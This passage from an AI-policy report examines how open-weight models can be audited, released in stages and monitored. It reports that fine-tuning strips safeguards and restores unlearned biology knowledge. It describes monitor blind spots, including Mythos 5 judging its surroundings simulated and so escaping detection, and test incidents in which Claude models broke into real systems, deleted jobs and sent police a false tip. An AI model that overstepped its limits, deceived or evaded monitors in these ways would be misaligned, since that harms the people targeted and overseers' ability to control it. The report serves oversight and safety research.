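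The argument that a model is unable to cause harm therefore still holds fairly well after fine-tuning, but it gets weaker as models improve. It was already weakening for Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached the top of most automated tests. OpenAI's test does not support the other main argument, that a model is not inclined to cause harm, because the researchers measured what the altered models could do when asked and did not look for harmful behavior that nobody had requested.

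### Suppressed knowledge comes back

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared tests that use only prompts with tests that alter the model in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They made 65 versions of a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove its knowledge of biology that might be relevant to weapons. They then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways, five of which used prompts and six changed the model's weights or internal activity.

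The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test for the best version from each method. Guessing at random would score 25%.

| Condition | Score on the biology test |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After unlearning | 24–32% |
| After the most effective prompt attack | 27–39% |
| After the most effective change to the model | 57–71% for seven methods, 36% for the eighth |

Seven of the eight methods for removing knowledge left most of it in the model, though an auditor who used only prompts would have concluded that most of it was gone. The eighth method resisted recovery better, but it damaged the model so much that the model often struggled to write fluently. Only 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the best methods, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight.

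Jain and colleagues' (2023) explanation is that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top, which more fine-tuning can remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes this explanation at the start.

Che and colleagues think auditors should use tampering as a test even when the weights will stay closed. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. An auditor who fine-tunes a model therefore gets a cautious estimate of what someone might later extract with a cleverer prompt. These results come from one small model, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

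Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, looked at what happens as models get larger. They estimated how dangerous a model would be to misuse by multiplying two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects × share of dangerous requests that the model complies with

The "safety gap" is the difference in this figure between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. For example, a model that gets 80% of the questions right and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If it complied with 95% without its safeguards, it would score 0.76, and the safety gap would be 0.72.

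In Meta's Llama 3 family, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. The combined score therefore stayed low for most intact models regardless of size, but grew with size once the safeguards were removed. Tests of the released versions alone would not have shown this growth. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The measure is only a proxy, and it could overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than the harmless ones in the test.

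Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two of these in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developers of the first, RepNoise, had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same model, data and code, and found that shuffling the order of the examples could make the defence fail. Random variation could also defeat the second safeguard, TAR, whose developers had claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 simulated attackers.

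Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims, like the rating on a household safe, which may certify only that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The problem has continued with newer defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that well-known attacks involving no fine-tuning raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. An auditor should give little weight to a developer's own figure for how long a safeguard lasts, at least until outsiders have tried to break it.

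### Would a finding of "no misaligned goals" survive fine-tuning?

Qi and colleagues distinguish between whether any attacker could remove a safeguard from an open model and whether an average user might remove it by accident. For dangerous knowledge, the first question is informative because the answer shows the most that attackers could get. It is much less informative for misaligned goals, because no audit of the original model can rule out that someone will deliberately train a harmful goal into a copy. For these goals, it is more useful to ask how often fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose unintentionally produces a misaligned model.

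People who change a model may misalign it by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. Dombrowski and colleagues cite this result as one way changes to an open model can go wrong, along with earlier work in which seemingly harmless training data weakened a model's refusals. Broad misalignment of this kind is hard for users to catch, because a firm that fine-tunes a model for one job will probably test it on that job, and the bad behavior may appear somewhere else.

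More reassuringly, Anthropic's tests of Claude Gov and of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals found at most modest increases in deception, so fine-tuning does not always ruin a model's alignment.

These results are compatible, since one shows that broad misalignment can happen and the others show cases where it did not. They do not establish how common such misalignment is, which probably depends on the model, the training data and the amount of training. A finding of "no misaligned goals" is a good starting assumption for a lightly changed copy, but weak evidence about a copy that an unknown person has changed in an unknown way.

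The finding is also hard to establish, since Anthropic could not fully rule out rare triggers for dangerous goals even in its own model. Fine-tuning could add more such triggers, by accident or on purpose. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who modifies an open model could insert a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off.

### Testing a range of versions

One response is to audit a sample of the derivatives that people are likely to make. *TamperBench* (2026), one of the standard tools now available for this, combines many kinds of modification, both hostile and harmless, with a shared set of tests for the altered models. The tests measure compliance with harmful requests and general ability, so it is mainly a tool for studying misuse.

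A version for misalignment would need different tests. Auditors could fine-tune copies of a model for a range of ordinary jobs, such as customer service, coding and role-play, then repeat the original tests for deception and sabotage on each copy. If 2 of 50 copies became broadly misaligned, prospective users would learn far more from that than from a clean result for the original. The auditors would still be guessing which changes people will make, but they could publish a list of the changes they tested so that users could check whether their own plans resembled any of them.

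In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider how much testing is reasonable by drawing on European Union law, which requires public measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. They recommend starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk. They also argue that, to provide meaningful information about risk, an evaluation must account for how people can access a model. Testing only the released version is therefore a poor way to evaluate an open model, which others can change.

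Tse and colleagues propose scaling the evaluation effort to a model's capability. An open release that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below the frontier would need only simplified tests. They also want developers to set triggers for re-evaluation, because a comparison at release cannot show how much harm may follow later.

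Scaling by capability makes sense for misuse, where the extra harm depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. It is less convincing for misalignment, because a strong closed model offers no protection when a weaker open one misbehaves. Being behind the frontier is also less reassuring when the frontier moves quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. With that lag, a leading open model released in December would roughly match the best closed models of August, when Anthropic raised its own risk rating to "low".

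Practice is far behind all of these proposals. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose four standards for evaluating open-weight models, PE1 to PE4, and review 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

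Instead of suppressing knowledge that may come back, a developer can try not to teach it at all. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best alternatives the researchers tested, and showed no visible loss of other abilities.

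Filtering gives incomplete protection, because a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The protection may also depend on how thoroughly a developer filters the data. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Half a dataset still leaves a lot for a model to learn from, so this result does not contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues.

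Filtering seems much less promising against misalignment. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent studies that filtering can produce lasting ignorance of a whole field of science, but works less well on simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to refuse harmful requests. There is no obvious body of specialist text that a developer could delete to prevent deception. A misaligned agent would also rely on skills such as coding and planning, which developers can't remove without making the model worse at what many people want it for.

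### Auditing again after release

One advantage of open weights for auditors is that anyone with the skill and the hardware can examine the model without asking the developer, for as long as a copy exists. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. A saved copy also stays the same, whereas outsiders who test a closed model through an API may not know which version they have, and the developer may withdraw it before anyone can repeat the test. With an open model, someone could return in two years with better methods and look for a hidden trigger that the first auditors missed.

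Testing by outsiders after the weights are released partly makes up for a weak audit before release. It can also be more independent, since the developer cannot redact the report or end the arrangement. But outsiders with only the weights cannot interview staff or inspect the training process, while an embedded evaluator may be able to do both.

Later audits are also likely to focus on the original model and its most popular derivatives. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of derivatives under further modification would be expensive. Copies that people fine-tune and keep private would receive no outside audit unless their owners arranged one.

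## What does staged release achieve if the last stage cannot be undone?

An audit before release depends on testers thinking of the right situations. Staged release adds evidence from ordinary use. The developer gives the model to a small group and uses what it observes to decide whether to give more people access. Each stage adds users with more varied aims, so faults the testers didn't anticipate can appear while few people are at risk from them.

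Staged release works only if problems show up at an early stage and the developer can then stop, by holding back the next stage or undoing the last one. A developer that keeps the weights can stop at any stage, but the developer of an open-weight model can stop only until it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues call open releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again.

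### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published the weights of the smallest version in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. None of these steps was reversible, but the early ones gave away only weaker models, so OpenAI could still have withheld the strongest one. In 2023 the researcher Irene Solaiman described a gradient of release options from fully closed to fully open, with hosted and API access in between. Developers who follow it widen access to a single model.

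Anthropic used a staged release in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes how Anthropic gave early access to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences. In late June, the Trump administration was still debating how best to release two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

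A closed developer can also stay at an intermediate stage indefinitely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models best at exploiting security flaws. It calls this a permanent approach, in contrast to the temporary limits that the Chinese developer Z.ai placed on its model GLM-5.3.

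### What developers tested on the way to open weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted two more weeks to test it and strengthen its controls. According to Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, access starts with vetted security partners in controlled settings, then expands to more users and an API, and ends with the release of the full weights.

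The steps followed each other quickly. The technology vendor noze found the model available through an API by 18 August (*GLM-5.3*, 2026), and Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the release of the weights on Hugging Face to 28 August. Z.ai had promised at launch to release them in two weeks. Tse and colleagues say that the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete, which is compatible with that promise if the evaluations went well. But outsiders cannot tell from a date set in advance which result would have made Z.ai wait longer.

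The new safeguards targeted misuse. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy, and fine-tuning can remove it.

When Z.ai released the weights, it published little about misalignment. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports scores for coding, hacking and office work, but none for deception, sabotage or other harmful behavior that nobody requested. Z.ai did expect some misbehavior. During training, it looked for ways the model might earn rewards without doing the task, and in the hacking tests it limited the agent to approved websites to keep it from cheating. Those precautions protect the training and the scores, but they don't measure how often the model cheats when nothing prevents it.

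Even so, the delay was unusual. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, left a slightly shorter gap of 12 days, releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and making the weights public on 4 November. Government testing of its earlier Kimi K3 had also concentrated on hacking. In July, American and British institutes found that K3 did not run code of its choice on a target, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

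Thinking Machines looked at misalignment more directly. Before releasing its model Inkling, it gave early access to four outside organisations, one of which, Apollo Research, tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. The company also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, but it tested those versions only for dangerous knowledge and skills. Apollo's findings therefore apply to the original model, and nobody reported running the same tests on an altered one.

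According to the company's combined summary of all four outside reviews, the reviewers found no capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open-weight models. Where they compared safeguards, they found none that were meaningfully weaker. Such comparisons with rival models are more useful for judging misuse than misalignment.

These tests took place before release, not between stages. The company released Inkling's full weights at launch in July, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes a more gradual route for future models. Defenders would get access first, then vetted researchers could examine the model's internals, and the public would use a monitored service before anyone could download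 the weights. At each stage the company would choose the most open option the evidence supports, which might mean never publishing the weights. It has not yet said what evidence would justify or halt a step, but it plans to publish stop conditions later.

### Why the last step needs stronger evidence

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on being able to stop. Suppose that publishing a sound model is worth 10 units to the developer and the world, and that publishing one with a serious fault costs 100. If *q* is the chance of such a fault, publishing beats withholding when

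(1 − *q*) × 10 > *q* × 100

This is true when *q* is below about 9%, so the developer has to be about 91% confident that the model is sound before it publishes the weights. Suppose instead that the next step is wider API access, with the same benefit, and that the developer could withdraw a faulty model quickly enough to limit the loss to 10. Then *q* only has to be below 50%, so the developer needs to be just over 50% confident.

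Waiting can also be valuable. Suppose the developer puts *q* at 5%, so publishing now has an expected value of 4.5. It could instead host the model for another month, losing 1 unit of benefit to the delay, and publish only if no fault appears. Whether waiting is better depends on how likely the month is to reveal a fault if one exists.

| Chance that the month reveals an existing fault | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting, then deciding | Chance of a fault after a clean month |
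|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5% |

In general, waiting pays when

chance of a fault × chance of seeing it × loss it would cause > cost of the delay

The developer cannot undo publication, so anything it learns afterwards comes too late to change the decision. But waiting helps only if it could change the developer's mind. In the second row it rarely would, and the developer loses by waiting even though publication is just as irreversible.

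Critics warned about GLM-5.3 both before and after its weights were released. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably speed up cyber threats significantly. Z.ai had not yet released the weights and could have waited. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) covered Anthropic's report on the model's cyberattack risk in October. When that report came out, people had already downloaded copies that nobody could revoke. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing closed models, so they have a commercial interest in such warnings, but the difference in timing matters whoever was right about the danger.

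Delay also has drawbacks. Hugging Face said it had used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, because the safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping. Competition can also make waiting less useful. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. Withholding the first model then loses much of its benefit against misuse, since attackers can use the rival's model. It loses less of its benefit against misalignment, because the rival's release does not spread the withheld model's faults.

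### What a short hosted period can miss

When misalignment is rare, a developer's situation is close to the one in the second row of the table. If a model does something seriously harmful in one session out of a million, there is only about a 10% chance that it will do so at all in 100,000 hosted sessions. A popular model could pass a million sessions soon after release, and by a hundred million it would almost certainly have done something seriously harmful many times.

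Hosting a model first also helps only if someone notices its faults during that period. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests, even though it had the records. If a fault in GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro took that long to find, the hosted period would have ended weeks earlier. A developer could host the model for longer or search the records more actively, but either way, two weeks without a reported fault is weak evidence that the model has none.

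Context-dependent misalignment is even harder to detect, because more sessions may not help. Security partners mostly give a model security work, and in GLM-5.3's case they did so in controlled settings. If a dangerous tendency appears only when an agent manages money over several months, or finds that it can reach its own weights, more bug hunts will not reveal it. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, which gives wider hosted use an advantage over controlled testing. It is therefore a mistake to rely on the partner stage alone and treat general API access as a formality before publication.

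The other objection is that staging shows how the original model behaves, while many people will use modified versions. Hugging Face lists 3 fine-tuned versions of GLM-5.3 and 37 quantizations, which are copies compressed to run on cheaper hardware. It counts about 410,000 downloads in a month. These numbers leave out versions that people keep private.

Developers can partly answer this objection by adding a stage before they release the weights. Thinking Machines' Tinker service lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data while the company keeps the weights. The company can monitor what customers do and cut off access. It presents this mainly as a way to limit misuse, but it could also help with misalignment. A developer could offer hosted fine-tuning for a few months, test a sample of the resulting models for deception and sabotage with its customers' agreement, and learn how often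 ordinary training goes wrong before it publishes the weights. The sample would be skewed, because people who want to train a harmful model would probably wait for the weights. It would still be a better guide to accidental misalignment than more tests of the original model.

### Common faults and time for defenders

Staging is much better at catching frequent faults than rare ones. A fault that appears in one session out of a thousand is almost certain to occur in 10,000 sessions. Frequent faults have included a GPT-4o update flattering users and Claude Opus 4.6 sending emails without permission. The developer of an open-weight model can correct such a fault in every copy only during the hosted period, before the weights are released.

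A delay also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the model. These repairs help against misaligned agents too, because an agent that breaks into systems on its own initiative relies on the same security flaws as a criminal.

Two weeks gives maintainers little time to fix their software. According to noze, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws on 18 August, four days after the launch. Only 53 had been disclosed. The rest were under embargo, which normally keeps the details private while maintainers prepare a fix. Some of those flaws may already have had fixes, and several organisations besides Z.ai had contributed to the list. But many volunteer maintainers would need more than two weeks to clear a backlog of that size. Security fixes also don't stop an agent from misusing access its owner has given it, for example by falsifying a report or deleting files it was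 supposed to keep.

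## Who notices misbehaviour when the developer cannot see how the model is used?

A fault too rare to appear in two weeks of hosted use may still be noticed later, if someone is monitoring the model when it occurs. Monitoring can stop harm in progress, and when it finds no misbehaviour, it adds to the clean record that Anthropic counts in a model's favour. That record is weak evidence if the monitors checked only a small part of what the model did, or if they could not recognise misbehaviour when they saw it.

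### From an attempt to a response

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes a four-step case for monitoring. A misaligned model would probably have to try more than once before it did serious harm. Some of those attempts would happen in monitored use, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and the company would then act in time.

Anthropic limited this argument to use inside the company and to harm it could still reverse. It addressed self-exfiltration and rogue deployments, where one success might be enough, separately. For outside customers, it argued instead that they use the models less and more conservatively than its own staff do.

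A formula makes the chain easier to examine. Let *c* be the share of the model's activity that someone monitors, *d* the chance of detecting an attempt that falls within that share, *n* the number of attempts, and *r* the chance that a detection leads to an effective response. Then

protection = *r* × [1 − (1 − *cd*)^*n*]

The product *cd* is the chance of catching any one attempt, so (1 − *cd*)^*n* is the chance that all *n* attempts go unnoticed. The numbers in this table are invented.

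| Case | *c* | *d* | *n* | *r* | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with good coverage and control | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Same developer, little coverage | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Same developer, little power to respond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Little coverage and little power to respond | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Good coverage and control, but only one attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.23 |

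Low coverage matters less if the model keeps trying to misbehave. At 5% coverage, about 114 attempts would give the same chance of a detection as 10 attempts at 50%, although some of the extra attempts might succeed before one is detected. A weak response is harder to make up for, because protection can never exceed *r*, however many attempts the monitors catch. The developer of an open-weight model has both problems, since it cannot see most copies and cannot recall them.

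### Ten attempts may count as one

The formula is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that monitors who miss one are no more likely to miss the next. Thefts by ten different employees of a company might be nearly independent, but ten copies of one model have the same weights, so they may disguise an act in the same way or misjudge a situation for the same reason.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor recognises this model's kind of misbehaviour either every time or never, with equal probability. The average *d* is still 0.5, but with the other values from the first row, protection falls from 0.85 to 0.45, and further attempts would hardly raise it.

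Anthropic found a real monitor failure of this sort in September, when it tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins its models had committed during cybersecurity tests. Monitors that checked the models' written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness caught the other break-ins but would have missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. The monitors would probably also have missed a break-in by another copy of Mythos 5 that reasoned the same way.

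The monitors are Claude models, so they may share blind spots with the models they check. In February, Anthropic considered deliberate collusion unlikely. It had run a few small tests in which a misaligned monitor might have deliberately overlooked another copy's bad behavior, and saw nothing concerning. Those tests provide less evidence about whether both copies would make the same unintentional mistake.

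Similarity between copies can also help the developer. Once staff have found one case of misbehaviour, they know what to search for in the records of every other copy, if they have those records.

Thezvi doubted the chain for another reason. Anthropic already detects and tolerates a good deal of misbehavior, such as over-eagerness to finish a task, and the early steps of something worse might look much the same. A reviewer could therefore dismiss an attempt that a monitor had correctly flagged. In the formula, *d* has to include the reviewer's judgement as well as the monitor's accuracy.

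### What Anthropic's monitors cover

In February, Anthropic's automated monitor sampled at least 10% of most employees' prompts to its coding agent. Anthropic had tested parts of the monitoring system, but never the whole process from a misaligned act to a person's response.

Coverage was much wider by August, though very uneven. According to figures ai.rud.is collected from the Risk Report, one monitor covered all the output from common agent software in which the model had reasoned at length. A second monitor, which also checked prompts, covered a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other traffic in which a model appeared to be using tools. About half of the text that passed through agent software reached the second monitor at some point, so a *c* of 0.5 is plausible for that part of the company's work.

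Average coverage is misleading if misbehavior is concentrated where coverage is low. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would have only about a 2% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts.

The software also raises far more alarms than people can investigate. A second stage filters them, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. According to thezvi's account of the test results, this filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real ones. That may be a reasonable tradeoff if the losses are random, but if the filter consistently discards one kind of misbehavior, repeated attempts will not make that kind more likely to be caught.

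Some agents ran with no monitoring. In one incident, an employee whose use of AI was outside the monitoring system gave an agent an open-ended task on computers that held very sensitive resources. The agent started others, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed the missing jobs and traced the deletions to the agents. Anthropic thinks this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

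A control can also fail without anyone realising. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting disabled the filters on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms for eleven months and also disabled the logging of suspicious traffic. About 50,000 people had access. The filters were meant to prevent misuse, not to catch a misaligned model, but the incident shows that a gap can last for months even at a company that publishes long reports on its safeguards.

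Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It used a newer model to check every message people sent during the period, and staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from its own teams or deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. A developer with complete records can therefore partly make up for a monitoring failure months later, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such records of how other people use it.

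Anthropic said in February that, beyond voluntary reports, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers. The protections it has described since then mostly address misuse. In August, it said that its generally released models come with classifiers that block prohibited hacking in real time. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) examines people and groups who abused Claude. Its move towards 30-day data retention is also meant to address misuse, because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

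These measures may still stop a misaligned model, because a classifier can block an attack whether the user or the model intended it. Anthropic calculated that Claude Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked the three break-ins it had studied closely. A separate safeguard that blocks dangerous autonomous actions in products such as its coding agent would have blocked two of the three. Neither safeguard is much use against sabotage that resembles ordinary work, such as a subtly falsified analysis, and neither is included with a model's weights.

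### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Disclosures between July and October provide a rough check on how quickly people notice when a model misbehaves. All the incidents occurred during tests, most of them at or for Anthropic.

| What happened | When | When someone found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | About 7 months |
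| Three other Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model acted against real targets in a UK AI Security Institute test | 25–28 July | By 4 August | At most 10 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the details of the second row. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

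Anthropic started its review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence was not especially hard to find. The weak point in the formula was *c*. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, and it ran the larger search only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

Even that search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the January incident while it was gathering material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious as the first four.

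Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that they had no internet access and seemed to believe it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead classed the behaviour as unauthorised acquisition of resources and interpreted it as a model pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

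By September, Anthropic had largely adopted a similar view. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight.

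The false tip came from a much more ordinary test, in which Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions".

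Bonifacic reported in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) that the police system treated the tip as spam and that it does not seem to have diverted any police resources. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its own logs. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitors reliably catch such behavior.

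Until late July, Anthropic's record of its cybersecurity tests appeared to show no misbehaviour, although it already contained at least two of the break-ins. The public list may still be incomplete. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked a Claude model to review the August report, and that the model criticised the company for fully redacting an incident that it rated among the most informative about alignment.

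### Misalignment that spreads after release

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model can become misaligned during use. A model might begin with mostly good motives and pass every audit, but one copy could then adopt a harmful goal in an unusual situation, such as being given a very ambitious task. If that copy leaves traces in shared code, memory files or public web pages, other copies may read them and start behaving the same way, even if the weights don't change.

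Redwood Research considers this kind of spread the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against people. A model that was misaligned from the start would have to hide it throughout training and testing, whereas if misalignment spreads after release, there may be nothing to find beforehand. Long-term goals would also tend to spread, because a copy with such a goal benefits when other copies work towards it.

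The nearest real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research regards this as an odd trait that spread through public posts. The trait was hardly stealthy, and Redwood Research thinks the dangerous version is still quite unlikely because current models are not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning.

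Anthropic had partly answered the argument in February, arguing that a copy could influence others inside the company only through plain text, in code or messages that people and monitors could read. If such text reached hundreds of copies over several days, someone would probably notice it before the damage became irreversible, and early attempts might well be clumsy. This answer is reasonable for a company with many technical staff working in the same codebase, but less reassuring if a problem could go unnoticed for 72 days.

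Of the reports that Redwood Research examined, only Anthropic's on Mythos Preview discussed spread during deployment, and its overall judgement did not take that discussion into account. Reports on models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta did not address spread during deployment.

As misbehaviour spreads, *n* in the formula grows and the attempts become less independent. The speed of detection then matters as well as its probability. As an illustration, if the number of affected sessions doubled every day, one session would become 128 in a week.

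Open weights could make this kind of spread easier or harder to contain. Copies on separate private networks have no shared memory or code, so a problem at one firm might stay there. But copies that read the same public websites or use the same public code could still influence one another, and nobody would have the records from all of them. A firm whose agents started to behave oddly might have no way to learn that the same thing had happened elsewhere a month earlier.

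### Who can monitor an open-weight model?

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can monitor it. A firm that logs and checks everything its agents do has better coverage of its own use than Anthropic reported for much of its internal traffic. If *c* is 1 and the other values are the same as in the first row of the table, the firm's protection would be 0.90.

Each firm protects only itself. Suppose ten firms each run a copy of the same model, with *c* and *d* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.9, and each copy makes one attempt at serious harm. The chance that at least one firm notices is 94%, the same as for a single developer who monitors all ten attempts. But the firm that notices can fix only its own copy, so each firm's protection is 0.23 instead of 0.85, even though the firms monitor just as carefully as the single developer. Most of the lost protection would return if the firm that noticed could warn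 the other nine in time and they acted on the warning.

A commercial host can check the traffic of many customers, so some of this activity can still be monitored in one place. If 40% of a model's use went through hosts and they inspected a tenth of it, they would cover 4% of all use. The real figure could be lower, since a host's abuse checks may not look for misaligned actions at all. Amazon's rule for keeping flagged traffic on Bedrock exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, so a later search like the one Anthropic ran over its old transcripts might find no saved transcripts.

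Researchers can also test public derivatives for deception or sabotage. They can learn about a derivative's tendencies this way, but not what it has done for its users.

When a harmful act comes to light, investigators may want to know which model was responsible. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that a detector can recognise. Developers of closed models usually add it while the model generates text, but this does not work for open weights because the user controls that process. The alternative is to train the pattern into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) evaluated the existing methods and found that none was durable under common changes such as fine-tuning, compression or merging the weights of several models.

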